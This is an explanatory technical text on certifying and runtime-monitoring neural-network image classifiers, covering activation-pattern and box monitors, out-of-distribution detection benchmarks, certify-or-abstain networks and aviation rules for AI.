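These results show that verifiers can handle more than small changes in pixel values. But someone still has to describe the danger accurately in mathematical terms. For camera images, the movements certified so far are much smaller than those of a real robot, and the generated images are only as realistic as the generator.

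Perturbation sets around known images do not cover new kinds of input. A digit classifier that receives a photograph of a cat must still answer with a digit, and the verifier may certify that answer. This can happen because the network can be just as stable around a meaningless input as around a real digit. Runtime monitors are meant to detect such inputs.

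## How runtime monitors are built and what they catch

A runtime monitor compares a network's internal values on each new input with values recorded earlier, usually on the training data, and raises an alarm when they don't match. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) tested a network trained on handwritten digits on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95.

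Many monitors use the same shapes as abstract interpretation, such as boxes, but build them around values from a finite list of recorded inputs instead of covering a whole perturbation set. Such a monitor can therefore show only whether a new input resembles the recorded ones.

The worked network can illustrate this. Suppose someone records its hidden units (h₁, h₂) on the inputs (−1, 0), (0.5, 0), (2, 0) and (2.5, 0). The network classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1.5, and the recorded vectors are

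(0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 2.5).

### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only which ReLUs are active. They build the monitor after training:

1. Run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. At a ReLU layer close to the output, write 1 for each unit with a positive output and 0 for each of the others.
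3. Store the patterns separately for each class.
4. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.

For a new input, the monitor checks whether the pattern is in the set for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if it is not.

The sets can be very large. With 40 units and γ = 2, each recorded pattern brings in 821 patterns, counting itself. The monitor therefore stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that tests one unit at a time and ends in "present" or "absent". A lookup takes at most one test per unit. In practice these diagrams can handle only about 200 units, so for wider layers the monitor tracks only the units that most strongly affect the class's score.

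In the worked network, the recorded patterns are 00 and 11. With γ = 0, the monitor raises an alarm whenever exactly one unit is active. With γ = 1, the set contains all four possible patterns, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

The original experiments used ordinary validation images, with no unfamiliar kinds of input. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of these images. The last column of the table is calculated from that error rate and the other two columns.

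| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With a larger tolerance γ, each alarm is more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. At γ = 2, nearly a third of the alarms indicated real errors, but the monitor missed five out of six errors. A stop-sign monitor tested on German traffic signs showed the same pattern. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced alarms from 32.92% of images to 4.58% and increased the share of alarms that indicated real errors from 10.13% to 54.54%.

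### Ranges and boxes

On/off patterns ignore how strongly a unit responds. A minimum-maximum monitor instead stores a range for each unit:

[smallest recorded value − δ, largest recorded value + δ],

where δ ≥ 0 is a small buffer. It raises an alarm if any unit leaves its range. Together, the ranges form a single box.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use several boxes for each class because a single box can enclose a lot of empty space. They record the unit values for correctly classified training images, group each class's vectors into clusters, and draw the smallest box around each cluster. They add clusters until another one brings little improvement. For each box, the monitor stores only the minimum and maximum value of each unit, regardless of the number of training images. For a new input, it checks only the boxes of the predicted class and raises an alarm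 if the vector lies in none of them. If it watches several layers, it accepts an input only when the vector at every layer lies in one of that layer's boxes for the predicted class.

For the four recorded vectors, a single box with δ = 0 allows h₁ and h₂ each to range over [0, 2.5]. Splitting the vectors into two clusters gives one box with both units in [0, 0.5] and another with both in [2, 2.5]. The table shows how each version treats five new inputs, ignoring the predicted class for simplicity.

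| New input | (h₁, h₂) | Margin | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.7 | accepts | accepts |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | accepts | alarm |
| (1.3, −1.1) | (0.2, 2.4) | −0.7 | accepts | alarm |
| (2.5, 0.1) | (2.6, 2.4) | 1.7 | alarm | alarm |
| (−100, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.5 | accepts | accepts |

The single box accepts the third input, although h₁ and h₂ are far apart here and were equal in every recorded vector. As in IBP, keeping a separate range for each value loses the relation between them. Two boxes reject this input, but they also reject (1, 0), the input on which the earlier certificates were based. The fourth input lies just outside the boxes and would be accepted with a buffer of δ = 0.1.

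In 2019, Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and used the rest as unfamiliar inputs. Their monitor took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 MNIST images across four layers, while the on/off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer. The on/off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units.

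Adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes removed all false alarms, because a box monitor never rejects an image it was built from. It often barely reduced the detection of new classes, which suggests that many false alarms came from having too few recorded images. The team also tried octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of units. Boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar images than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

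### Comparisons under common conditions

These early papers used different networks and different definitions of an error. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) put 19 monitors into one tool and found that none was best for every kind of unfamiliar input. It scored most of the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random unfamiliar input a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On one MNIST network, a monitor called GradNorm scored 89% for images with random noise but 0% for images with inverted colours, because it gave every inverted image a lower alarm score than the ordinary digits.

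Another monitor, MDS, scored 100% on inverted images when run on a graphics card but 12% on an ordinary processor. The internal values differed by at most about 0.000001, but one step of the calculation greatly amplified the difference. Rounding can therefore make monitors unreliable, as it can certificates.

The box monitor outputs only a yes or no, so it has no AUROC. Azeem and colleagues tuned it and other monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The Gaussian monitor sets each unit's range from that unit's mean and standard deviation, and allows a limited number of violations.

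| Share of images that raised an alarm | Box monitor | Gaussian monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST digits | 9% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 99% |
| Clothing | 1% | 91% |
| Digits with random noise | 9% | 29% |

The box monitor raised more alarms on ordinary digits than on clothing, and neither monitor could tell noisy digits from clean ones. The tuning may partly explain these results, because it relied on random search and the box monitor failed even on the photographs it was tuned to detect. When the tuning target was Japanese characters instead, the box monitor outperformed the others in the comparison on most noisy or distorted digits.

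*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. One version counts how many monitored values lie outside the nearest box, and another adds up how far outside they are. The best results usually came from averaging the scores for all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each class. In the worked example, the vector (2.6, 2.4) has one value outside the nearest box, by 0.1, while (1, 1) has two, by 0.5 each. A threshold can therefore accept the first and reject the second.

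They tested the method on OpenOOD, a benchmark that applies every monitor to the same trained networks. The table gives the share of familiar images that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. "Very different" images include house numbers and textures, while "similar" ones show new classes of everyday objects. The confidence method uses the network's highest class probability, and the nearest-neighbour method compares each input with stored training examples. The box scores are the averaged distance-based scores.

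| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Box scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | very different | 31.7% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 48.2% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 58.7% | 53.7% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 54.8% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet | very different | 51.5% | 34.1% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | similar | 65.7% | 70.9% | 68.0% |

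Box scores do well on very different images, although SCALE, a method that adjusts the network's activations, reached 16.5% on ImageNet. On similar images, all three methods in the table would have to reject at least a third of normal inputs to catch 95% of new ones. The main comparison leaves out the original yes-or-no boxes, so it does not show how much of the performance comes from the scores.

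Networks can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the actual errors of a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It compares a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output with two monitors that do not use the network's internal values. One checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within the planned range, and the other checks image statistics such as brightness. The percentages are shares of all 2,212 test images.

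| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The box monitor caught only a fifth of the errors, but it raised less than half as many false alarms as either of the others. The three monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they caught nearly half, but they also rejected correct results for 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that rejecting so many correct results is still unacceptable for safety-critical use.

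The box monitor did much worse on corrupted images. Under the strongest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The monitor flagged only 6% of those failures, but 46% of the images on which the network still succeeded. It probably missed so many failures because it checks one vector for each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when the network finds none. The image-statistics monitor caught every failure at this noise level, but only because it rejected every image.

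### Choosing the layer and the tolerance

Monitors usually track layers near the output, where inputs of the same class tend to produce similar values. Earlier layers respond more to colours, edges and textures. The best layers to monitor depend on which inputs the monitor is meant to catch. When Yahiaoui and colleagues monitored three convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 83.5% to 90.0% for images very different from that dataset, but fell from 79.6% to 77.1% for images similar to it.

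*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) counts how many units across several layers leave their ranges. On 12 tabular datasets, its average AUROC was at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best separate detector. It outperformed almost all the separate detectors even when the network had random, untrained weights. Ranges can therefore reveal unusual data without depending on anything the network has learned. This is useful for filtering inputs, but an alarm does not necessarily indicate an error.

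They also compared ways of setting the ranges. Ranges running from the smallest to the largest recorded value gave the fewest false alarms, but their AUROC never exceeded 0.76. Cutting off a small share of the most extreme values raised the AUROC to about 0.8. Otherwise, one extreme image can stretch a range so far that the monitor misses many unusual inputs.

The other settings involve the same compromise. A larger γ, a wider buffer or fewer clusters makes a monitor accept more inputs, both good and bad. For an MNIST network trained on five digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images. Designers usually choose these settings on validation data, but the false-alarm rate may be different in use. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for models that control robots. One monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data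 but had a rate of 26.5% in use. Another, which counted the steps since the robot last made progress, often raised the alarm too late for stopping the robot to save much time.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be impractical when a system makes many decisions. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), a monitor for a vehicle on a laboratory track had a false-alarm rate of 0.62%, which at ten images per second is one false alarm every 16 seconds on average. Cheng lowered the rate by building the monitor from propagated bounds. Some other monitors in the same experiment gave no false alarms, but they rarely gave any warning.

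### What an alarm or an accepted input means

Researchers sometimes call these monitors sound because the stored shape contains every recorded vector, so an alarm proves that the new vector matches none of them. Soundness means something different for a verifier. In 2018, Cheng and his co-authors considered the monitor's guarantee an advantage for certification because it requires no assumption about probabilities. But an alarm does not prove that the network made an error, and most alarms in their MNIST experiment were for correctly classified images.

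A monitor can accept an input that the network misclassifies. Its boxes also contain vectors that were never recorded, and the network may be wrong on the inputs that produce them. Very different inputs can also produce the same vector. In the worked network, (−1, 0) and (−100, 0) both switch off both ReLUs and give (0, 0), so a monitor that watches only this layer cannot tell them apart, however tight its boxes are. If (−100, 0) actually belongs to the other class, the network misclassifies it and the monitor accepts the result.

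Monitors can also detect faults in the machine that runs the network. *TERMon* (2026) reduces the network's behaviour to eight numbers and checks their ranges in hardware. It was effective at detecting faults that changed this behaviour but less effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the paper does not present it as a defence against attacks. An adversary can search for an input that the network misclassifies while its internal values still pass the monitor's checks.

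## Choosing between certificates and monitors, and combining them

A certificate covers every input in one perturbation set, including inputs an attacker chooses, but gives no information about inputs outside that set. A monitor checks every input that arrives but proves nothing about the network's answer. A system can also try to compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, and withhold its answer if the attempt fails.

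| | Certificates before deployment | Runtime monitor | Certificate for each live input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | the network picks the correct class throughout a perturbation set | an alarm means the internal values lie outside the recorded shape | the network picks the same class throughout the set around the received input |
| Inputs covered | sets around known, labelled inputs, or a whole operating range if there are few input variables | every input received | every input for which the bounds are tight enough |
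| Main cost | before deployment, sometimes 1,000 seconds or more per image | one pass over the recorded data, then a quick check per input | on every input, during operation |
| Typical failure | the verifier returns "unknown" | a false alarm or a missed error | the system withholds a correct answer |
| Fallback | needed for everything outside the certified sets | must take over after every alarm | must take over whenever the bounds fail |

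Certificates for test images do not cover new images from a camera. They show how often the network is provably stable on similar images, which helps developers decide whether to deploy it. Only a certificate for a whole operating range protects live inputs without further checks. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses and suggest approximate diagnostic methods for other uses.

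Monitors have a different limitation in camera systems, where they can detect errors only indirectly, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Conventional runtime checks can often measure the relevant quantity directly, such as the pressure in a tank, but a camera system has no independent record of whether a pedestrian is there. Its monitors can instead compare several sensors, apply physical laws, check consistency over time, or examine the network's internal values.

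The fallback must also have enough time to work. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its camera takes ten images per second. If the monitor needs five images to detect a missed obstacle, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to brake. Braking may then be too late, even though the monitor detected the obstacle.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if one ignores computing time, allowing a model to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly at most doubles the radius at which it can be robust.

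A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image if it classifies the unperturbed image correctly and, for every input within ε of that image, either gives the correct class or rejects the input. Rejecting the unperturbed image counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on the same images:

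1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within ε/2 of the received one for an input that the detector accepts, and return its class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. The search can always succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of the received input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so it gives the correct class for any such input it accepts.

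For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, with a point of class A at 0 and a point of class B at 1.2. A detector that answers A below 0.2, rejects from 0.2 to 1, and answers B above 1 is robust at distance 1 on both points. If an attacker moves the class A point to 0.4, the detector rejects it. The only accepted inputs within 0.5 of 0.4 lie between −0.1 and 0.2, so the new classifier returns A. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

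The search is usually far too slow to use, because it must solve a hard optimisation problem to find an accepted input. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. The construction needs no extra data, so a very strong detector would imply a surprising advance in classification.

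Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and later attacks broke many of these defences.

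Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. Certified results on CIFAR-10 fit this relation. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Tramèr considers this comparison weaker evidence, since unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier.

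The theorem does not limit the detection of naturally unfamiliar inputs, because its definitions cover only inputs within ε of ordinary ones. A picture of a shoe is far from every handwritten digit, so a monitor could reject every shoe and still be no help in building a robust digit classifier. The theorem is, however, a reason not to rely on a simple monitor to stop small attacks. Many of the detectors that Tramèr examined apply a simple test to a network's internal values, as do the monitors in the previous section.

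### Monitors built from propagated bounds

An ordinary box monitor may raise an alarm because the lighting differs slightly from that in the recorded data. Cheng prevents this by building the monitor from intervals instead of single values. For each recorded input, IBP bounds every monitored unit over all changes of at most ε. The monitor's range for a unit then runs from the smallest lower bound to the largest upper bound. No input within ε of a recorded one can raise an alarm, so an alarm proves that the new input is further than ε from every recorded input.

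In the monitoring example for the worked network, one box had both hidden units in [0, 0.5] and the other had both in [2, 2.5]. With ε = 0.1, IBP widens each recorded active value by 0.2 in both directions, so the intervals become [0, 0.7] and [1.8, 2.7]. The input (2.5, 0.1) differs from the recorded input (2.5, 0) by only 0.1 and gives hidden values (2.6, 2.4). It no longer raises an alarm, but (1, 0) still does.

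Similarly, a monitor of on/off patterns stores 1 if a unit's whole interval is positive, 0 if none of it is, and "either" if the ReLU is unstable. A pattern with k "either" entries stands for 2^k ordinary patterns, but a binary decision diagram can represent them compactly by leaving out the tests for those units.

On the laboratory track, this construction reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, or one false alarm every 80 seconds. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary.

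While loose bounds make a verifier prove less, they make a monitor accept more. If ε = 0.3 in the worked network, both ReLUs become unstable around the recorded input (0.5, 0), so the on/off monitor accepts every pattern. Its guarantee still holds, but only because it never raises an alarm. Cheng's method can also start the perturbation at a hidden layer, so the intervals grow through fewer layers, but the guarantee then applies to perturbations of hidden values instead of images.

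This monitor is guaranteed to accept any input within ε of a recorded image, whether the change is harmless or adversarial. The network therefore needs other protection near the recorded data, such as certificates.

### Certified detection of unfamiliar inputs

Attackers can also start from an unfamiliar input and change it until the network becomes confident. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced a defense called GOOD in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. GOOD uses IBP to compute an upper bound on the network's confidence over the whole perturbation set around an unfamiliar training image, and trains the network to lower that bound.

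GOOD applies IBP to the classifier itself, which limits it to fairly shallow networks and lowers their accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 and got a standard accuracy of about 87%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. Their own method, ProoD, moves the proof to a separate small network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar. If an ordinary classifier gives class y the probability p(y|x), and there are K classes, the combined system gives it

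q(x) p(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

When the discriminator considers an input unfamiliar, all classes get nearly the same probability. Since p(y|x) is at most 1, the system's confidence anywhere in the perturbation set is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (upper bound on q).

With ten classes and an upper bound of 0.2 on q, the confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. This bound holds for any classifier, including a deep network that no verifier could handle.

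The discriminator has five layers plus pooling, and IBP has to bound only its single output. Its training uses the ordinary output for familiar images and the IBP upper bound, with a radius of 0.01, for unfamiliar ones. The classifier is then trained as part of the combined system, with the discriminator fixed.

Meinke and colleagues compared ProoD with outlier exposure, which trains a network to have low confidence on a large collection of unrelated images. The table gives the AUROC, with low confidence as the alarm score. In the "worst case" columns, an attacker may change every unfamiliar image by up to 0.01 per pixel. The worst-case figures for ProoD are guaranteed minimums, but those for outlier exposure come from attacks, so its true worst case could be lower.

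| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Outlier exposure | Worst case, under attack | ProoD | Worst case, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 97.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 92.3% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet animals | aircraft | 99.7% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet animals | flowers | 96.9% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

ProoD's standard accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of outlier exposure's on all three datasets. Its AUROC under attack was at most 1.4 points above the guaranteed minimum, so IBP was almost exact and a more elaborate verifier would gain little.

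The guarantees are still too weak for many practical uses. An operator has to choose a confidence threshold for accepting images. For a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, Meinke and colleagues found no useful bound on how many perturbed unfamiliar images it would also accept. ProoD also needs a suitable collection of unfamiliar images for training. It does not protect familiar images from attack, although it can be combined with a robustly trained classifier.

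ProoD does correct another weakness of ReLU networks, whose confidence tends towards 1 far from the training data. In the worked network, the margin at (t, t) is 2t + 1.5 for positive t, so the network is almost certain about the distant input (100, 100). ProoD requires the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. With these weights, q falls towards zero and the confidence towards 1/K if the last hidden layer's values grow as the input moves away. Meinke and colleagues proved this under a mild condition that held in every case they checked.

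### Certify or abstain

A system can also withhold its prediction unless it can certify the input it receives. If an attacker changed x into x′ by moving each pixel at most ε, then x lies in the certified set around x′, so the network gives both the same class, even though the system never receives x.

For example, suppose the network from the worked example receives (1.2, −0.2). The margin is 1.1, and IBP shows that it stays at least 0.1 when each coordinate changes by at most 0.25. If the input was perturbed from (1, 0), or from any other point in that square, the network would have picked the same class for the original. That class could still be wrong for both inputs, because the calculation doesn't use the correct label.

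Abstaining can also make a smaller certified radius sufficient. Suppose a system answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε/2. If it would answer on both x and x′, which are at most ε apart, the point halfway between them lies in both certified sets, so x and x′ have the same class. An attack of size up to ε can then make the system abstain but cannot change its answer to another class. This is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem, and the guarantee covers only originals that the system would have answered. To protect every original, the system must certify the full radius ε around the received input.

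Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build abstention into the network. Their GloRo networks have an extra class meaning "not certified". For each rival class i, L_i is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, like the one in the certifier that Murray examined. In the tighter of two versions, the extra class has the score

largest value of s(x, i) + L_i ε over all rivals i.

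If the predicted class still has the highest score, its margin over every rival class i exceeds L_i ε, which certifies the prediction at Euclidean radius ε. The extra class is never the correct label during training, so training encourages larger margins and smaller Lipschitz constants without a special certified loss.

The method bounds the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. In the worked network, both layers have a factor of √2, so the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. A margin of 1.5 at (1, 0) therefore certifies every Euclidean radius below 0.75, and 0.75 is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The bound is looser in most networks. Leino and colleagues also found it loose when the limit on the perturbation applies to each pixel separately, where methods such as IBP work better.

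The constants do not depend on the input, so the system can compute them once after training. Certifying an image then takes little more than an ordinary forward pass. The table gives the time several methods took to certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Method | Whole test set | Average per image |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 0.4 s | 0.00004 s |
| BCP, which uses local Lipschitz bounds | 5.8 s | 0.0006 s |
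| An older convex relaxation method | 2,515.6 s | 0.25 s |
| Randomised smoothing | 36,845.5 s | 3.7 s |

A camera that takes ten images per second leaves 0.1 seconds for each, so the last two methods would fall behind at these speeds. If a complete verifier needed 1,000 seconds for a hard image, the camera would take another 10,000 images before it finished. IBP is fast enough, but on networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP it would certify far fewer images than branch and bound does. If a network will be certified live, developers should therefore train it with the bound that the system will use in operation.

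Abstention is frequent even with fast bounds. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network had a standard accuracy of 77.0% and a certified accuracy of 58.4%, so a system using it would abstain or answer wrongly on 41.6% of test images even without an attack. A follow-up paper, *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), describes a weaker requirement for image classes that are easy to confuse. It lets the network answer when a small group of top-ranked classes is certain to stay ahead of all the others, even if the order within the group could change.

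An attacker can also cause abstention deliberately. At (1, 0), IBP certifies the network from the worked example at radius 0.25. If the attacker moves the input to (1, −0.25), the IBP bound falls to zero and the system abstains, although the true margin stays at 0.5 or more throughout the new input set. If the fallback is an emergency stop, the attacker can stop the vehicle without causing a misclassification.

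### Using a monitor and live certificates together

A system can require both a certificate and the monitor's approval before it answers. The table shows this rule applied to the worked network, using IBP at radius 0.3 and the original two-box monitor, again ignoring the predicted class.

| Input | Margin | IBP at radius 0.3 | Monitor | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 1.5 | certifies | accepts | answers |
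| (2.25, −0.2) | 1.1 | fails | accepts | abstains |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | certifies | alarm | abstains |
| (1, −2) | −1.5 | certifies the other class | alarm | abstains |
| (−100, 0) | 1.5 | certifies | accepts | answers |

The monitor rejects (1, −2), the attacked input from the earlier example, for which IBP certified the wrong answer. The certificate requirement rejects (2.25, −0.2), whose internal values look normal, because IBP cannot show that its prediction is stable. But each check adds its own false rejections, so the combination also rejects (1, 0), which the network classifies correctly.

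Neither check stops the input (−100, 0), because its internal values match a recorded vector and small changes to the input do not affect its margin. Two checks that depend on the same network can therefore miss the same input. A range check on the inputs or a second sensor would catch this one.

### What aviation rules and standards ask for

Aviation regulators are still working out which evidence to accept for neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, including detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

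In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including verification, robustness testing and performance monitoring. EASA also says authorities should ask how developers verify a model's robustness and how operators detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper does not mention formal proof, and it prescribes neither certificates nor monitors. Certificates could still support the robustness evidence, and monitors could help operators detect drift and unexpected behaviour.

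The choice of method is largely left to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) examines EASA's concepts for defining where an AI component may operate. It reports that EASA sets objectives for these concepts but that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

Fallbacks will become harder to design as automation increases. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on draft guidance that extends to "Level 3" systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A monitor cannot hand control to a pilot if none is available, so such a system needs an automatic fallback that is safe on its own.

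The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.
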